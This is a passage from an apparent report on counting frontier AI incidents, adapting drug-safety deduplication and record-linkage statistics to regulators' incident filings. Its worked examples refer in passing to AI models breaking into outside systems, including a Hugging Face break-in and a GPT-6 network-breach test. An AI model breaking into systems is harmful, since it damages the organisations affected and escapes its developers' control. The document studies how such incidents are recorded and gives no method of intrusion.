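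Duplicates slightly raised the share of serious cases in the FDA sample. With duplicates included, 2,032 of the 2,297 reports (88%) had a serious outcome. Counting each duplicate set once leaves 1,381 serious cases out of 1,633 (85%). The shift is small because most cases in the sample were serious. But serious cases had 1.47 reports each on average, compared with 1.05 for the others. In a pool where half of the incidents were serious, the same difference in reports per case would raise the apparent share to 58%.

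### Warning signals that duplicates create or hide

Regulators also search pooled reports for unusual combinations, such as one drug and one reaction. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual approach compares how common a reaction is among reports on one drug with how common it is among reports on all other drugs. An unusually high proportion is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction.

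An AI regulator could use a common measure, the *reporting odds ratio*, to check whether one developer's models break into outside systems unusually often. The figures here are invented.

| | Break-ins | Other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | a = 4 | b = 16 |
| All other developers | c = 10 | d = 70 |

The odds that one of Developer A's incidents is a break-in are a/b, or 4 to 16. For the other developers they are c/d, or 10 to 70. Dividing the first by the second gives ad/bc = (4 × 70) / (16 × 10) = 1.75. A ratio of 1 would mean that break-ins make up the same share of Developer A's incidents as of everyone else's. The next table shows what happens if some of these incidents are recorded three times each.

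| Incidents with three records each | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 0.49 to 6.3 |
| Developer A's break-ins | 5.25 | 1.9 to 14 |
| Other developers' break-ins | 0.58 | 0.18 to 1.9 |
| All incidents | 1.75 | 0.84 to 3.7 |

*Severe cutaneous adverse reactions to anti-osteoporosis drugs* used a typical warning rule for drug data, which requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a range entirely above 1. Developer A doesn't meet this rule without duplicates, but it does once its break-ins have three records each, so the duplicates alone create the warning. If every incident has three records, the ratio is correct but the range is too narrow, for the same reason as before.

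Duplicates can also hide a real warning. Suppose Developer A had eight break-ins and 12 other incidents. The ratio would be 4.67, with a range that starts at about 1.5, so it would meet the rule. If each of the other developers' ten break-ins were then recorded three times, the ratio would fall to 1.56 and the warning would disappear, even though Developer A's own records had not changed. Janiczak and colleagues call such false negatives the more insidious error. A false warning prompts someone to read the reports, who may then notice the copies.

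#### Quinine and niraparib

Kiguba and colleagues note that duplicates exaggerated the signal linking quinine to low blood platelets. If all 28 duplicates among the 141 reports were extra copies, 113 cases remain, and the count was 25% too high. The odds ratio would also have been 25% too high if the other reports in the database had no duplicates, and too high by less if they had some. The duplicates did not create the signal, since 113 cases remain without them.

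A more extreme example involves niraparib, a cancer drug sold by GSK. Tian and colleagues studied niraparib and three related drugs in the FDA's database and found a reporting odds ratio of 471.20 between niraparib and lymphangioleiomyomatosis, a rare lung disease, based on 16 reports. Schilder, Golembesky and colleagues (2023) investigated the figure in *Adverse event profiles of PARP inhibitors* because nobody had previously linked the disease to this class of drugs.

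Tian and colleagues had removed duplicates by identification number, which removes repeated versions of one report but misses copies that different companies filed under different numbers. When Schilder and colleagues ran the data through automated matching software, six reports were left. They obtained the details through a freedom of information request. All six had the same country, medical history, treatment dates, suspected drugs and niraparib lot number. Three lacked the patient's age and the date of the event, but nothing in the six reports conflicted. GSK's own database had one case, which matched the six reports.

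| Method of removing duplicates | Reports left | Approximate odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Identification numbers | 16 | 471 |
| Automated matching | 6 | 177 |
| Reading the case details | 1 | 29 |

The second and third ratios are rough calculations that change only the number of niraparib reports. They suggest that software alone would have left a huge false signal. Even with a single report, the ratio is about 29, because the disease is so rare that one case stands out. Schilder and colleagues warn that ratios based on one case are notoriously unstable. A rule requiring three reports would reject this signal, but only after someone had found the duplicates.

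Schilder and colleagues worked for GSK, which had an interest in clearing its drug. Still, six separate patients with this rare disease would be very unlikely to share a treatment history and a lot number. Five of the reports came from other manufacturers, whose drugs the patient had also taken. Similarly, one accident involving an AI agent that combines models from several developers could lead to a report from each developer. An analyst might then mistake these reports for a cluster of accidents involving an unusual combination of models.

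*'Extreme Duplication' in the US FDA Adverse Events Reporting System Database* (Hauben, Reich and colleagues, 2007) describes a large signal that appeared during a demonstration of commercial software. Most of the reports behind the signal were duplicates, even though the software already included a procedure for removing them.

Removing old versions of reports is still necessary and can shrink a database considerably. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* started with 21.6 million FDA records and kept only the latest version of each numbered case, which left 18.3 million. But two companies' reports on one patient have different case numbers, so this step would keep both.

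#### Masking

Hidden signals are harder to document because people rarely investigate a combination that looks normal. Fusaroli and colleagues give an example from the WHO's database, after removing suspected duplicates. It involves the antidepressant venlafaxine and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. Statins are an established cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of the rhabdomyolysis reports in the database. These reports make the condition look common in general, which raises the number of cases expected for any other drug.

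By 2003 the database had 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis with venlafaxine, against an expected 23, so there was no sign of a problem. When the researchers removed the statin reports, 14 remained against an expected six, and a signal appeared. With the statin reports included, it didn't appear until 2010, about seven years later.

Those reports were about different patients, but copies of a single incident would raise the expected number in the same way. In a small pool of frontier AI incidents, the OECD's eleven records of the Hugging Face break-in could make break-ins look routine. That could draw attention away from another developer whose models had broken into three or four companies.

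For this kind of screening, Janiczak and colleagues think that removing duplicates with an imperfect method is probably better than leaving them in. That seems right as long as the method makes similar errors for every developer. A method that worked well only on detailed filings would miss more duplicates from developers who write vague ones, and that alone would shift their ratios.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

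Analysts can also use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many incidents are on neither. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose the AI Office lists 20 incidents, California lists 15, and ten are on both lists. The AI Office has two-thirds of California's incidents, which suggests that it learns of two-thirds of all incidents. If its 20 incidents are two-thirds of the total, the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two lists contain 25 different incidents, so about five are on neither.

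The estimate depends heavily on correct matching. If the analyst misses four of the ten links, the overlap appears to be six, and the estimate becomes 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. The lists then seem to contain 29 different incidents, four too many, with another 21 on neither list, 16 too many. False links have the opposite effect. Two of them would raise the overlap to 12 and lower the estimate to 25, with only two incidents on neither list.

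Even with perfect matching, chance would give the estimate in this example a 95% margin of about seven incidents either way. The four missed links shift the estimate by 20, nearly three times as much. Standard error margins don't account for this shift because the usual formulas treat the links as correct.

The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. This assumption is likely to fail when the same developer files both reports. Suppose there are 60 incidents, but developers notice only 30 of them and file 20 of those in Europe and 15 in California, with an overlap of ten. The estimate is again 30, which leaves out the 30 incidents that developers never noticed. At best, two lists of developers' filings give an estimate of how many incidents developers know about.

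*A manufacturer-aware cross-system benchmark for pediatric pharmacovigilance signal concordance* examined whether warning signals in American drug reports also appeared in Canadian ones. A company may file the same case in both countries, and the two databases would then agree simply because they contained the same patient. The researchers therefore removed Canadian reports whose company case number also appeared in the American data, but they couldn't screen reports that lacked a company case number.

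Differences between the laws distort the estimate in the other direction. If five of the AI Office's 20 incidents don't meet California's definition, they can't be on California's list, so including them would make California's system look less complete than it is. Leaving them out gives 15 × 15 / 10 = 22.5, an estimate of how many incidents qualify under both laws.

It would be better to compare developers' filings with a list of reports from other people. California's public portal could supply one, since a victim may report an incident that the developer hasn't noticed. News-based databases could also help, but they aren't fully independent because some of their stories come from the filings. For now, outsiders can't use the method because California's and New York's annual totals won't show the overlap.

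### False merges can hide a real cluster

Similar incidents are the easiest to merge by mistake, so analysts who merge records whenever they look similar may hide the clusters that an early warning system should detect.

Suppose a developer's models usually cause about one break-in per quarter, then cause four in one quarter. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, four or more would happen by chance in only about 2% of quarters, so a regulator would have good reason to call the company. But the four filings concern the same developer, the same type of event and roughly the same dates. A loose matching rule would treat them as copies of one report, and the quarter would look ordinary.

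False merges can also hide a signal based on the odds ratio. In the earlier example, Developer A had eight break-ins and the ratio was 4.67. If the matching rule wrongly combined those eight into two, the ratio would fall to 1.17. Duplicates can exaggerate a cluster, but removing them carelessly can erase a real one, which is particularly serious because the cluster may point to a fault that is still causing harm.

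A correct total is weak evidence that the records behind it are correct, because counting one event twice and merging two events into one record can cancel out. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had two records dated 1 December 2026. One described an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks. The other combined what appears to be the same attack with a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models breached a simulated network in the UK. The total is right, since there are two records for two events, but someone counting attacks on governments would find two instead of one, and someone looking for the test would find it in the same record as a real attack.

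### What two published AI trends count

The best-known recent figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. It reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022.

These totals count incidents, not articles, so an incident covered by 40 articles should add only one. For duplication alone to explain the rise, at least 129 of the 362 incidents would have to be duplicates, and more if 2024 also had some. That is very unlikely, because editors check for existing entries. Chance doesn't explain the rise either. Under the Poisson rule, the difference is more than five times its standard deviation, and it would still be nearly three times if the true standard deviation were 1.8 times as large.

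So the number of incidents in the database did go up, but that doesn't show that AI systems caused 55% more harm. One recorded incident can cover a single victim or thousands, so the count could change if people report different kinds of events. Stanford HAI notes that coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent incidents. In its roundup for February to April, the AI Incident Database (2026) observed that deepfake scams are prominent in reporting and "therefore reflected in our ingestion trends". Editors also change past years' totals when they add older incidents, so figures from different editions of the *AI Index* may not be comparable.

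Press accounts can blur the difference between reports and incidents. In TIME magazine, Booth (2026) wrote that "reports of AI-related incidents" rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and, in the same sentence, that "incidents" in the first ten months of 2025 had passed the 2024 total. The database's counts of reports and incidents can grow at very different rates. Between the 2022 and 2024 counts given earlier, reports grew by about half while incidents grew by about 150%, because the average number of reports per incident fell from nearly seven to about four. Using reports to measure the trend would have badly understated the growth in incidents.

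The same confusion can affect charts. The AI Incident Database published an analysis of news coverage that describes one of its figures as showing all incidents since 1996, but each point in the figure is a report. An incident with 40 articles would have 40 points, so a dense area could reflect a single widely reported incident.

Stanford HAI's other series comes from the OECD's monitor, which recorded a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and an average of 326 a month over six months. Strictly speaking, these figures count neither articles nor incidents. An article that appears after four days is likely to become a new record, so the number of records per incident depends on how long the story stays in the news.

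Suppose 300 incidents happen every month, and 5% of them return to the news once after the four days, each time creating a new record. The monitor would show 315 incidents. If AI became a bigger political issue and 20% of incidents returned twice, it would show 420, a third more, even though the real number of incidents hadn't changed. Nobody has published how often incidents actually return to the news, so it's impossible to say how much of the rise in the OECD's series comes from longer coverage.

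According to the OECD, the monitor has used language models to select and group events since November 2024, and used older machine-learning techniques before that. Until the OECD finishes reprocessing the older entries with the new method, comparing counts from before and after November 2024 partly compares two ways of counting, much like comparing counts from before and after New York's law took effect.

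The monitor's headline number is broader still, because it includes hazards as well as incidents. In early December 2026 it was about 19,533, and one of the entries was a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse. Comparing growth in this number with the monthly incident figures would mix warnings about the future with events that had already happened.

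Stanford HAI points out that both databases show a sharp increase. This is somewhat reassuring, because the databases group articles so differently that they are unlikely to have the same duplication problem. But both depend on press coverage, so more intense coverage of AI would raise both counts.

Measuring incidents as a share of all AI news is one way to adjust for heavier coverage. That share has fallen, according to the OECD's monitor. If incident stories and other AI stories were split into extra records at the same rate, the splitting would not change the share. If incident stories stay in the news longer than other AI stories, they would gain more extra records and their share would look too high, which makes the fall more convincing.

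The same reasoning applies to comparisons between types of incident. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes, such as cyberattacks and child safety, and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. This is a sound way to study media attention, but as a measure of how often each type of incident happens, it would give more weight to events like the Hugging Face break-in, which stayed in the news for weeks, than to a scam that one newspaper covered for a day.

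## The statistics of deciding whether two records describe the same incident

*Record linkage* means deciding which records refer to the same person or event without a reliable shared identifier. Census offices, disease registries and human rights investigators have worked on it for decades. The same logic applies to AI incidents, but the statistical estimates have to come from AI incident records, and nobody has published any.

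### Exact matching and hand-written rules

Exact matching links two records only if they agree on every field they have in common. It produces few false merges when the fields are detailed, but one error in a shared field prevents a match. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, mention a Georgia law that required voter registrations to match other official records exactly, so a typing error could put a registration on hold. Exact matching would also fail to link the water-plant filings, because their dates differ.

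A looser version allows a fixed number of disagreements. If an analyst compares developer, type of event, number of injured and date, and allows one mismatch, the two plant filings match. Two unrelated break-ins by the same developer's models that injured nobody would also match, because they differ only in the date. The method gives every field equal weight, although fields are rarely equally informative.

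Hand-written rules can be more selective. An analyst might link two records if the developer is the same and the dates are within three days, or if both name the same victim and the same month. The rules can also draw on expert knowledge, for example that the date in a Californian record may be the date of discovery. Tregunno and colleagues note that many drug-safety organisations rely on such rules. However, *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage* warns that rules often miss too many true matches when the data are noisy.

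Rules also allow only two results, match or no match. Binette and Steorts give an example from testimony about killings in El Salvador's civil war, where two records have the same date of death, the same municipality, and similar but garbled names. They could describe one man, or a father and son. We can only estimate the probability that such a pair is a match.

### Comparing text that is not identical

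Names and descriptions rarely match exactly, so most systems measure how similar two texts are. The simplest measure, edit distance, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. Changing "Mythos" to "Mitos", the misspelling in one of the OECD's records, takes two edits. Changing "Opus 4.6" to "Opus 4.7" takes only one, though they are different models that broke into different systems. A rule that matched any names within two edits of each other would catch the misspelling but also wrongly merge the two models.

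Ordinary names have the same problem. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that on a common measure, where 1 is a perfect match, "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97, while "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50. Spelling is a poor guide when the same thing has two names, and *EnsembleLink* (2026) tries to fix this by using language models to compare meaning. That would help match "the agent switched off a pump" with "an outage at a water utility" when both describe the same AI incident. It would help much less in distinguishing two vague filings about different break-ins, because their meanings are alike.

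As with the FDA's drug reports, a high similarity score also means little if unrelated records often score as highly.

### Weighing the evidence field by field

Probabilistic linkage accounts for coincidental matches in every field of a record. In 1959 Newcombe and colleagues used an early computer to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. No single detail was reliable, so they combined names, initials and birthplaces. Fellegi and Sunter, who worked at Canada's statistics bureau, gave the approach its mathematical form in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), and their version is still standard.

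Each field has two probabilities:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when two records are true duplicates. It falls below 1 because of errors, updates and differences between forms.
- *u* is the chance that the field agrees when two records are unrelated. It is high for fields with few possible values.

If the field agrees, its *match weight* is log₂(*m*/*u*). If it disagrees, the weight is log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each point of weight doubles the odds that the records are duplicates, and each negative point halves them. If the fields are independent, an analyst can add the weights.

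Suppose a pool holds 60 records of AI incidents. They make 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs, of which 20 are true duplicates. The values below are invented.

| Comparison | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates within a day | 0.9 | 0.02 | +5.5 | −3.3 |
| Same developer | 0.99 | 0.25 | +2.0 | −6.2 |
| Same type of event | 0.7 | 0.2 | +1.8 | −1.4 |

A shared date is strong evidence that two records match, because unrelated records seldom have the same date. A shared developer is weak evidence, since a quarter of unrelated pairs have one, but different developers nearly rule out a match. Different incident types are little evidence against a match, because two offices may classify the same event differently.

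A pair that agrees on all three fields has a total weight of 9.3. Converting that to a probability also requires accounting for how rare duplicates are. The starting odds are 20 to 1,750, which is a weight of −6.5. MoJ Analytical Services, the UK Ministry of Justice's data team, explains in the documentation for its linkage software, Splink, that the starting weight is added to the field weights. The sum here is 2.8, or odds of about 7 to 1, so the probability that the pair is a duplicate is about 88%.

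Counting pairs gives the same answer. About 62% of the 20 true duplicate pairs (0.9 × 0.99 × 0.7) agree on all three fields, which is about 12.5 pairs. About 0.1% of the 1,750 unrelated pairs (0.02 × 0.25 × 0.2) also agree on all three, which is about 1.8 pairs. So about 12.5 of the 14.2 matching pairs are true duplicates.

If the records give only the month, true duplicates agree on the date more often (*m* = 0.95), but unrelated pairs also agree by chance much more often (*u* = 0.15). About 13 true duplicates and 13 unrelated pairs then agree on everything, so the probability that such a pair is a duplicate falls to about 50%.

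The starting odds that a pair is a duplicate depend on the size of the pool. With 600 records, 200 duplicate pairs, and the same *m* and *u*, a pair that agreed fully on date, developer and type would be only 41% likely to be a duplicate. The number of unrelated pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of records, so a larger pool is likely to contain more pairs that agree by chance.

### Two thresholds and a human in between

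In Fellegi and Sunter's method, the program links pairs that score above an upper threshold, keeps pairs that score below a lower threshold separate, and sends the rest to a person. The example has only a few patterns to consider.

| Fields that agree | Total weight | Duplicates expected | Unrelated pairs expected | Chance of being a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date, developer, type | 9.3 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 88% |
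| Date, developer | 6.1 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 43% |
| Date, type | 1.1 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 2% |
| Developer, type | 0.5 | 1.4 | 85.8 | 2% |
| One or none | below −2 | 0.7 | 1,650 | under 1% |

With thresholds at 8 and 3, the program would link about 14 pairs and send about 12 to a reader. If the reader judged those 12 correctly, the process would find about 18 of the 20 duplicates and make about two false merges. The other two duplicates would be among the more than 1,700 pairs that nobody read.

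The two water-plant filings would be among those missed. They agree on developer and presumably on type, but their dates are three days apart, so the probability that they describe the same incident is only about 2%. The analyst can improve on this by adding a middle level of agreement for dates two or three days apart. If 4% of duplicates and 2.5% of unrelated pairs fall in that level, the probability rises to 20%. If the analyst knows that developers often confuse the date of an event with the date of its discovery, and therefore expects 20% of duplicates to fall in that level, the probability rises to 56%.

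Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any two error rates the user will tolerate, their rule sends as few pairs as possible to the middle group. They cared about this because manual checking was expensive. Too many doubtful pairs can also make people careless. Barrett and colleagues refer to an evaluation in which staff at drug regulators, overwhelmed by false positives, misclassified some true duplicates.

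Another way to set thresholds is to weigh how bad each kind of error is, an approach Binette and Steorts trace to a 1968 paper by Tepping. If a false merge is as bad as a missed link, merging two records makes sense when the probability that they describe the same incident is above 50%. If a false merge is ten times as bad, merging makes sense only above 10/11, or about 91%, so a pair at 88% would stay separate.

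### Where the probabilities come from

If someone has already identified a set of true duplicates, an analyst can estimate *m* and *u* by counting how often each field agrees, but *FlexRL* (2026) notes that such labelled pairs are seldom available. Most modern software estimates *m* and *u* from the unlabelled records. It starts with a guess, uses it to find pairs that look like duplicates, re-estimates the probabilities from those pairs, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

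This works best with a lot of data. Fellegi and Sunter warned that estimates from small files can vary considerably by chance, and a pool of 60 records is tiny by their standards. Even if someone identified all 20 duplicates by hand, the estimate of *m* would be rough. Suppose the developer field agrees in only 90% of duplicates. There would still be a 12% chance that all 20 pairs agreed, and the analyst might then put *m* at 0.99. That would make the penalty for a disagreement −6.2 instead of −2.9, so one wrongly recorded developer could cause a true match to be missed.

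It is safer to choose cautious values and check whether changing them alters the conclusion. The designers of the WHO's matching software fitted it using only 38 groups of known duplicates. None contained a large error in a date or an age, but the designers still assumed that at least 1% of records had one.

### Blocking

Comparing every pair of records is impractical in large files. Two lists of 100,000 records each make ten billion pairs, which Fellegi and Sunter considered too many for the largest computers of 1969. *Blocking* solves this by comparing only records that share a basic feature, such as a year of birth or a similar-sounding surname.

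Blocking can miss duplicates because the program treats records in different blocks as unrelated without comparing them. Adjusting the thresholds later won't recover those pairs. In the 60-record example, blocking by developer would cut the 1,770 pairs to about 460 and lose only one true duplicate in a hundred. But a witness's report that doesn't name the developer would be in no developer's block, so the program would never compare it with the company's own filing. Blocking by month would separate the developer's corrected European report on the water plant, which moves the start to 28 February, from the Californian record dated 5 March.

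Analysts can reduce the number of duplicates that blocking misses by blocking several times on different fields. The WHO's software compares two drug reports only if they share at least one drug and one broad category of reaction. Even so, a full search of about three million reports took around 100 hours in the mid-2000s. A pool of 60 records is small enough to compare every pair, so blocking would only add a risk of missing duplicates.

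### Rare values, near misses and blanks

The basic method gives every agreement on a field the same weight, whatever the matching value is. In *Duplicate detection in adverse drug reaction surveillance*, Norén, Orre and colleagues (2007) adapted a more discriminating version, the *hit-miss model*, for the WHO's database. It assumes that both records share one true value for the field, and that each record either gives that value (a hit), gives a random value (a miss) or leaves the field blank.

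If errors and blanks are rare, the weight for agreement on a value is roughly log₂(1/β), where β is the share of records with that value. Agreement on a rare value therefore raises the score much more than agreement on a common one. In the WHO data, two reports from the United States gained 1.03 points for matching countries, while two from Iceland gained 18.45. All disagreements within a field have the same penalty, but the penalty is smaller for fields in which true duplicates often differ. A mismatched drug lowered the score by 2.30 points and a mismatched symptom by only 0.68. The penalty for a mismatched event type in AI filings should be small too.

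A blank field adds zero to the match score because it isn't evidence for or against a match. For example, the first European filing about the water plant doesn't name the plant, but the first news story does. Treating that blank as a disagreement would wrongly count against a match.

Norén and colleagues also gave partial credit for ages and dates that were close but not identical. Agreement on a full date added about 12 points, on year and month about 8, and on the year alone about 3.5. The dates 30 December 1999 and 2 January 2000 received 3.18 points, although the day, month and year all differ.

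The combined score can find duplicates that people overlook. In a test on Norwegian reports, the two reports in the highest-scoring pair had no symptoms in common, gave ages of 50 and 51, and were dated ten days apart, so the match wasn't obvious to the researchers. But both listed the same six drugs, an unusual combination, and the Norwegian centre confirmed that two doctors at one hospital had reported the same case. Two AI records that list the same six affected organisations would be a similarly convincing match, even if their dates differed.

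Suppose six developers account for 40%, 25%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 5% of the records in the 60-record pool. If the developer field has no errors, two records that match on date, type and developer have an 82% probability of being duplicates when the developer is the largest, and 97% when it is the smallest.

That second figure is somewhat suspect. Barrett and colleagues dropped the reporting country from the newest version of the WHO's software because including it had in effect lowered the bar for a match in countries with few reports, and having fewer reports doesn't make duplication more likely. The old version may therefore have produced more false matches in some countries. A small AI developer could have the same problem. If its only three records come from three separate break-ins in one week, the model would be especially likely to merge them.

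### When a few developers produce all the records

Adding up weights is valid only if the fields are independent, both among true duplicates and among unrelated pairs. *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale*, an introduction to the ministry's Splink software, gives the example of city and postcode. If two addresses share a postcode, the fact that they also share a city adds almost no information, but a simple sum would count both.

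Frontier AI records are likely to violate the assumption badly, because one developer's break-ins tend to cluster in time and its staff will probably describe them in similar words. Records of two different incidents are therefore more likely to share a type, a date and even some phrases if they involve the same developer.

The effect can be large. In the worked example, 20% of unrelated pairs share a type and 2% have dates within a day. Suppose that 50% of unrelated pairs from the same developer share a type, and that 8% of unrelated pairs with the same developer and type have dates within a day. These numbers are compatible with the *u* values in the table, but about 17.5 unrelated pairs would agree on everything, ten times as many as before. The probability that a fully matching pair is a duplicate would fall from 88% to 42%.

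Norén and colleagues correct for this by reducing the weight of fields that tend to go together. If break-ins make up 20% of all records but 60% of one developer's, their method would subtract log₂(0.6/0.2), or about 1.6 points, when two of that developer's records both describe break-ins. The correction covers only pairs of fields, so it can still overstate the evidence when three or more are connected. It also needs reliable frequencies, and six records from a developer are too few to tell whether its true share of break-ins is 30% or 80%.

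The newest WHO software calculates how common each drug and reaction is within each country, and learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature. Its designers labelled more than 1,500 additional pairs for this, nearly as many as there are possible pairs in the 60-record pool.

Fellegi and Sunter thought that their method would tolerate quite a lot of dependence between fields as long as the records contained enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts describe a later study that supports them. Modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields were poor at telling records apart, and made little difference when they were good. The fields are poor in a filing that has only a date, a category and a vague sentence, so dependence probably matters there.

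Some pairs are also related without being duplicates. In the Norwegian test, the software flagged three reports from one dentist about the same drug and reaction on the same date, but they concerned three patients, aged 8, 18 and 29. The model compares only two possibilities, that reports describe the same case or that they are unrelated, and these reports had too much in common to look unrelated. A reader of AI records therefore needs a third label, such as "related but separate", which also shows that the incidents may have a common cause.

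### How pairs chain into oversized groups

After judging the pairs, the analyst has to group the records. The usual approach assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, all three describe the same incident. This is true if every match is correct, but one false match can join two groups that are otherwise clearly separate.

Wrong merges often happen because of a record with little information. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle. A third record with only the name matches both restaurants because it contains nothing that conflicts with either, so the program merges them without comparing their addresses. A vague AI incident report could cause a program to merge the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins in the same way.

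Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* that the risk grows with the number of records. A rough calculation shows why. Randomly scattered false links start to join records into large groups once there are about half as many links as records. With 60 records, that takes about 30 false links, or an error rate of 1.7% among the unrelated pairs. With 6,000 records, an error rate of 0.017% is enough.

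Chaining sometimes helps, because it can reunite copies that the program failed to link directly. In tests by Pavani and colleagues, it raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.32 to 0.89 on a set of bibliographic records whose matches were mostly right. On a set of five million records with less reliable matches, it cut the same measure from 0.67 to almost zero.

A stricter method is to require every pair in a group to match. The WHO's database now works this way, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Deduplication through vigiMatch*. This method would keep the two restaurants separate, but it also breaks up true groups. If the software matches each true pair with 90% probability, independently of the others, it will match all three pairs in a group of three records 73% of the time. A group of five has ten pairs, and the software would match them all only 35% of the time,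 so the incidents with the most reports would be the most likely to remain split.

Pavani and colleagues propose an intermediate method. Their program forms small groups from the strongest matches, then compares representative records from two groups before merging them. A single clear contradiction blocks the merge. They also require more confidence when records have few completed fields. Analysts can follow the same procedure by hand. Before joining two groups of AI incident records, they should compare the most detailed record in each, and they should leave a vague record unassigned if it fits both groups.

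### What matters in a small pool

Most of the technical work on linkage aims to save computing time and human labour, but these savings matter less for a pool of frontier AI incidents this small. Reading all 1,770 pairs at a minute each would take about 30 hours. A language model could also do a first pass, if confidentiality rules allowed it. Pavani and colleagues paid about $450 per million pairs for a language model to label their data, at around two seconds per pair. At those rates, labelling the whole pool would cost less than a dollar and take about an hour.

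Some records, including many of the WHO's drug reports, have too little detail to match even an identical copy. Reading every pair won't help with these, and Norén and colleagues write that "lack of information cannot be compensated for with advanced algorithms". In the 60-record example, a witness's report that gives only the month and type of event would have a 20% probability of matching an identical copy.

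One more good field can be enough to decide whether two records are duplicates. Suppose both records name the affected organisation, and this field agrees in 90% of duplicates and 1% of unrelated pairs. Agreement adds 6.5 points and raises the probability that the month-only match is a duplicate from 50% to 99%, whereas learning the exact day would raise it only to 88%. In a small pool, the best use of match weights is probably to help an official decide which missing fact is worth a telephone call to the developer. Norén and colleagues resolved their doubtful Norwegian pairs by asking the national centre.

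People outside the regulators usually can't ask, but if they need only a total, they don't have to decide whether each pair matches. In the example, merging just the pairs that agree on all three fields would leave 46 incidents, and also merging those that agree on date and developer would leave 34. If each duplicated incident has two records and the values of *m* and *u* are right, adding up the match probabilities of all 1,770 pairs gives 20 expected duplicates, and therefore 40 incidents. The estimate depends on those values, so an analyst should repeat the sum with less favourable ones and publish the range.

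## How well matching methods perform when tested

The 60-record example used invented probabilities. To test a method on real records, researchers must either use pairs already known to be duplicates or non-duplicates, or have someone check the method's answers afterwards. Nobody appears to have published such a test on confidential AI filings. The most thorough test of a system in daily use was on drug reports, and a few newer tests use news stories about AI incidents.

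### Two versions of the WHO's software

The WHO's matching software, vigiMatch, has been in use for more than a decade. In October 2026, Barrett and colleagues, who work at the Uppsala centre that develops it, published a comparison of the old version with a new one.

The old version adds up match weights and flags a pair if the total is above the average score of known duplicates. Its developers chose this threshold because the one they originally calculated was unstable and tended to rise. If the scores of true duplicates are spread evenly around the average, the software will miss about half of them.

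The new version uses a classifier trained on labelled examples to set how much each comparison counts and how high the total must be for a match. The score is still a weighted sum, so a person can see which details produced a match. Drugs and vaccines have separate classifiers, partly because people who receive the same vaccine are often similar in age. Both classifiers reject any pair whose age, sex and dates together count against a match, however well the drugs and reactions agree. A similar rule for AI records could reject a pair with conflicting dates and victims even if the developer and type of event were the same.

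Both versions use the hit-miss model, but the old one uses worldwide data to work out how rare a drug or reaction is, while the new one uses the rates in the country both reports come from.

The other big change is that the new version collects every date in a report, including those in the written narrative, while the old one compares only the date the reaction started. The new version ignores 1 January, because some organisations used to enter that date when they didn't know the day and month. Collecting dates from the narrative could help match the water-plant filings, which would share a date if the European narrative mentioned the discovery on 5 March.

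### Precision on random pairs, recall on known duplicates

*Precision* is the share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates. To measure it, Barrett and colleagues fed random pairs of reports to each version until it had flagged 100, and a doctor then read those 100. The new drug classifier processed 20.5 billion pairs before it had flagged 100.

*Recall* is the share of true duplicates that a method finds. To measure it, the researchers counted how many duplicates the software found from five lists of known duplicates, which they had kept out of the training data. The lists came from drug-safety organisations in the United States, the UK, Spain and the Netherlands. The researchers couldn't measure recall using random pairs, because nobody knows how many duplicates the software missed among the billions of pairs it didn't flag.

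| | Old version, drugs | New version, drugs | New version, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Recall, from worst to best list | 24% to 53% | 40% to 86% | 80% to 85% |
| True duplicates flagged per billion pairs | 1.85 | 2.63 | 28.75 |
| False alarms per billion pairs | 2.66 | 2.24 | 2.50 |

The old version has no vaccine results because it produced so many false matches on vaccine reports that the centre stopped using it for them.

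The improvement in recall for drugs is well supported because the new version found more of the duplicates on every list. The gain in precision is less certain because, with only 100 pairs per version, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 27 percentage points.

The recall figures also depend on how the organisations compiled their lists. Most of the British, Spanish and Dutch pairs came from reports that cited another report's case number, a clue that the new version also uses. When the researchers removed that clue, the new version still did better than the old one on every list. Perfect recall was impossible because some true duplicates had so little detail in the WHO's anonymised data that even a human reader couldn't match them.

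The vaccine and drug classifiers raised false alarms at about the same rate. The vaccine classifier looks far more precise because true duplicates were 11 times as common among the vaccine pairs. The vaccine set has far fewer unrelated pairs for each duplicate because it contains only 1.8 million reports, compared with 26.9 million drug reports. A small pool of AI filings would have the same advantage. In the 60-record example, about one pair in 90 is a duplicate. But filings with little detail would produce many more false alarms, which could cancel out the advantage.

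### When reports are too uniform

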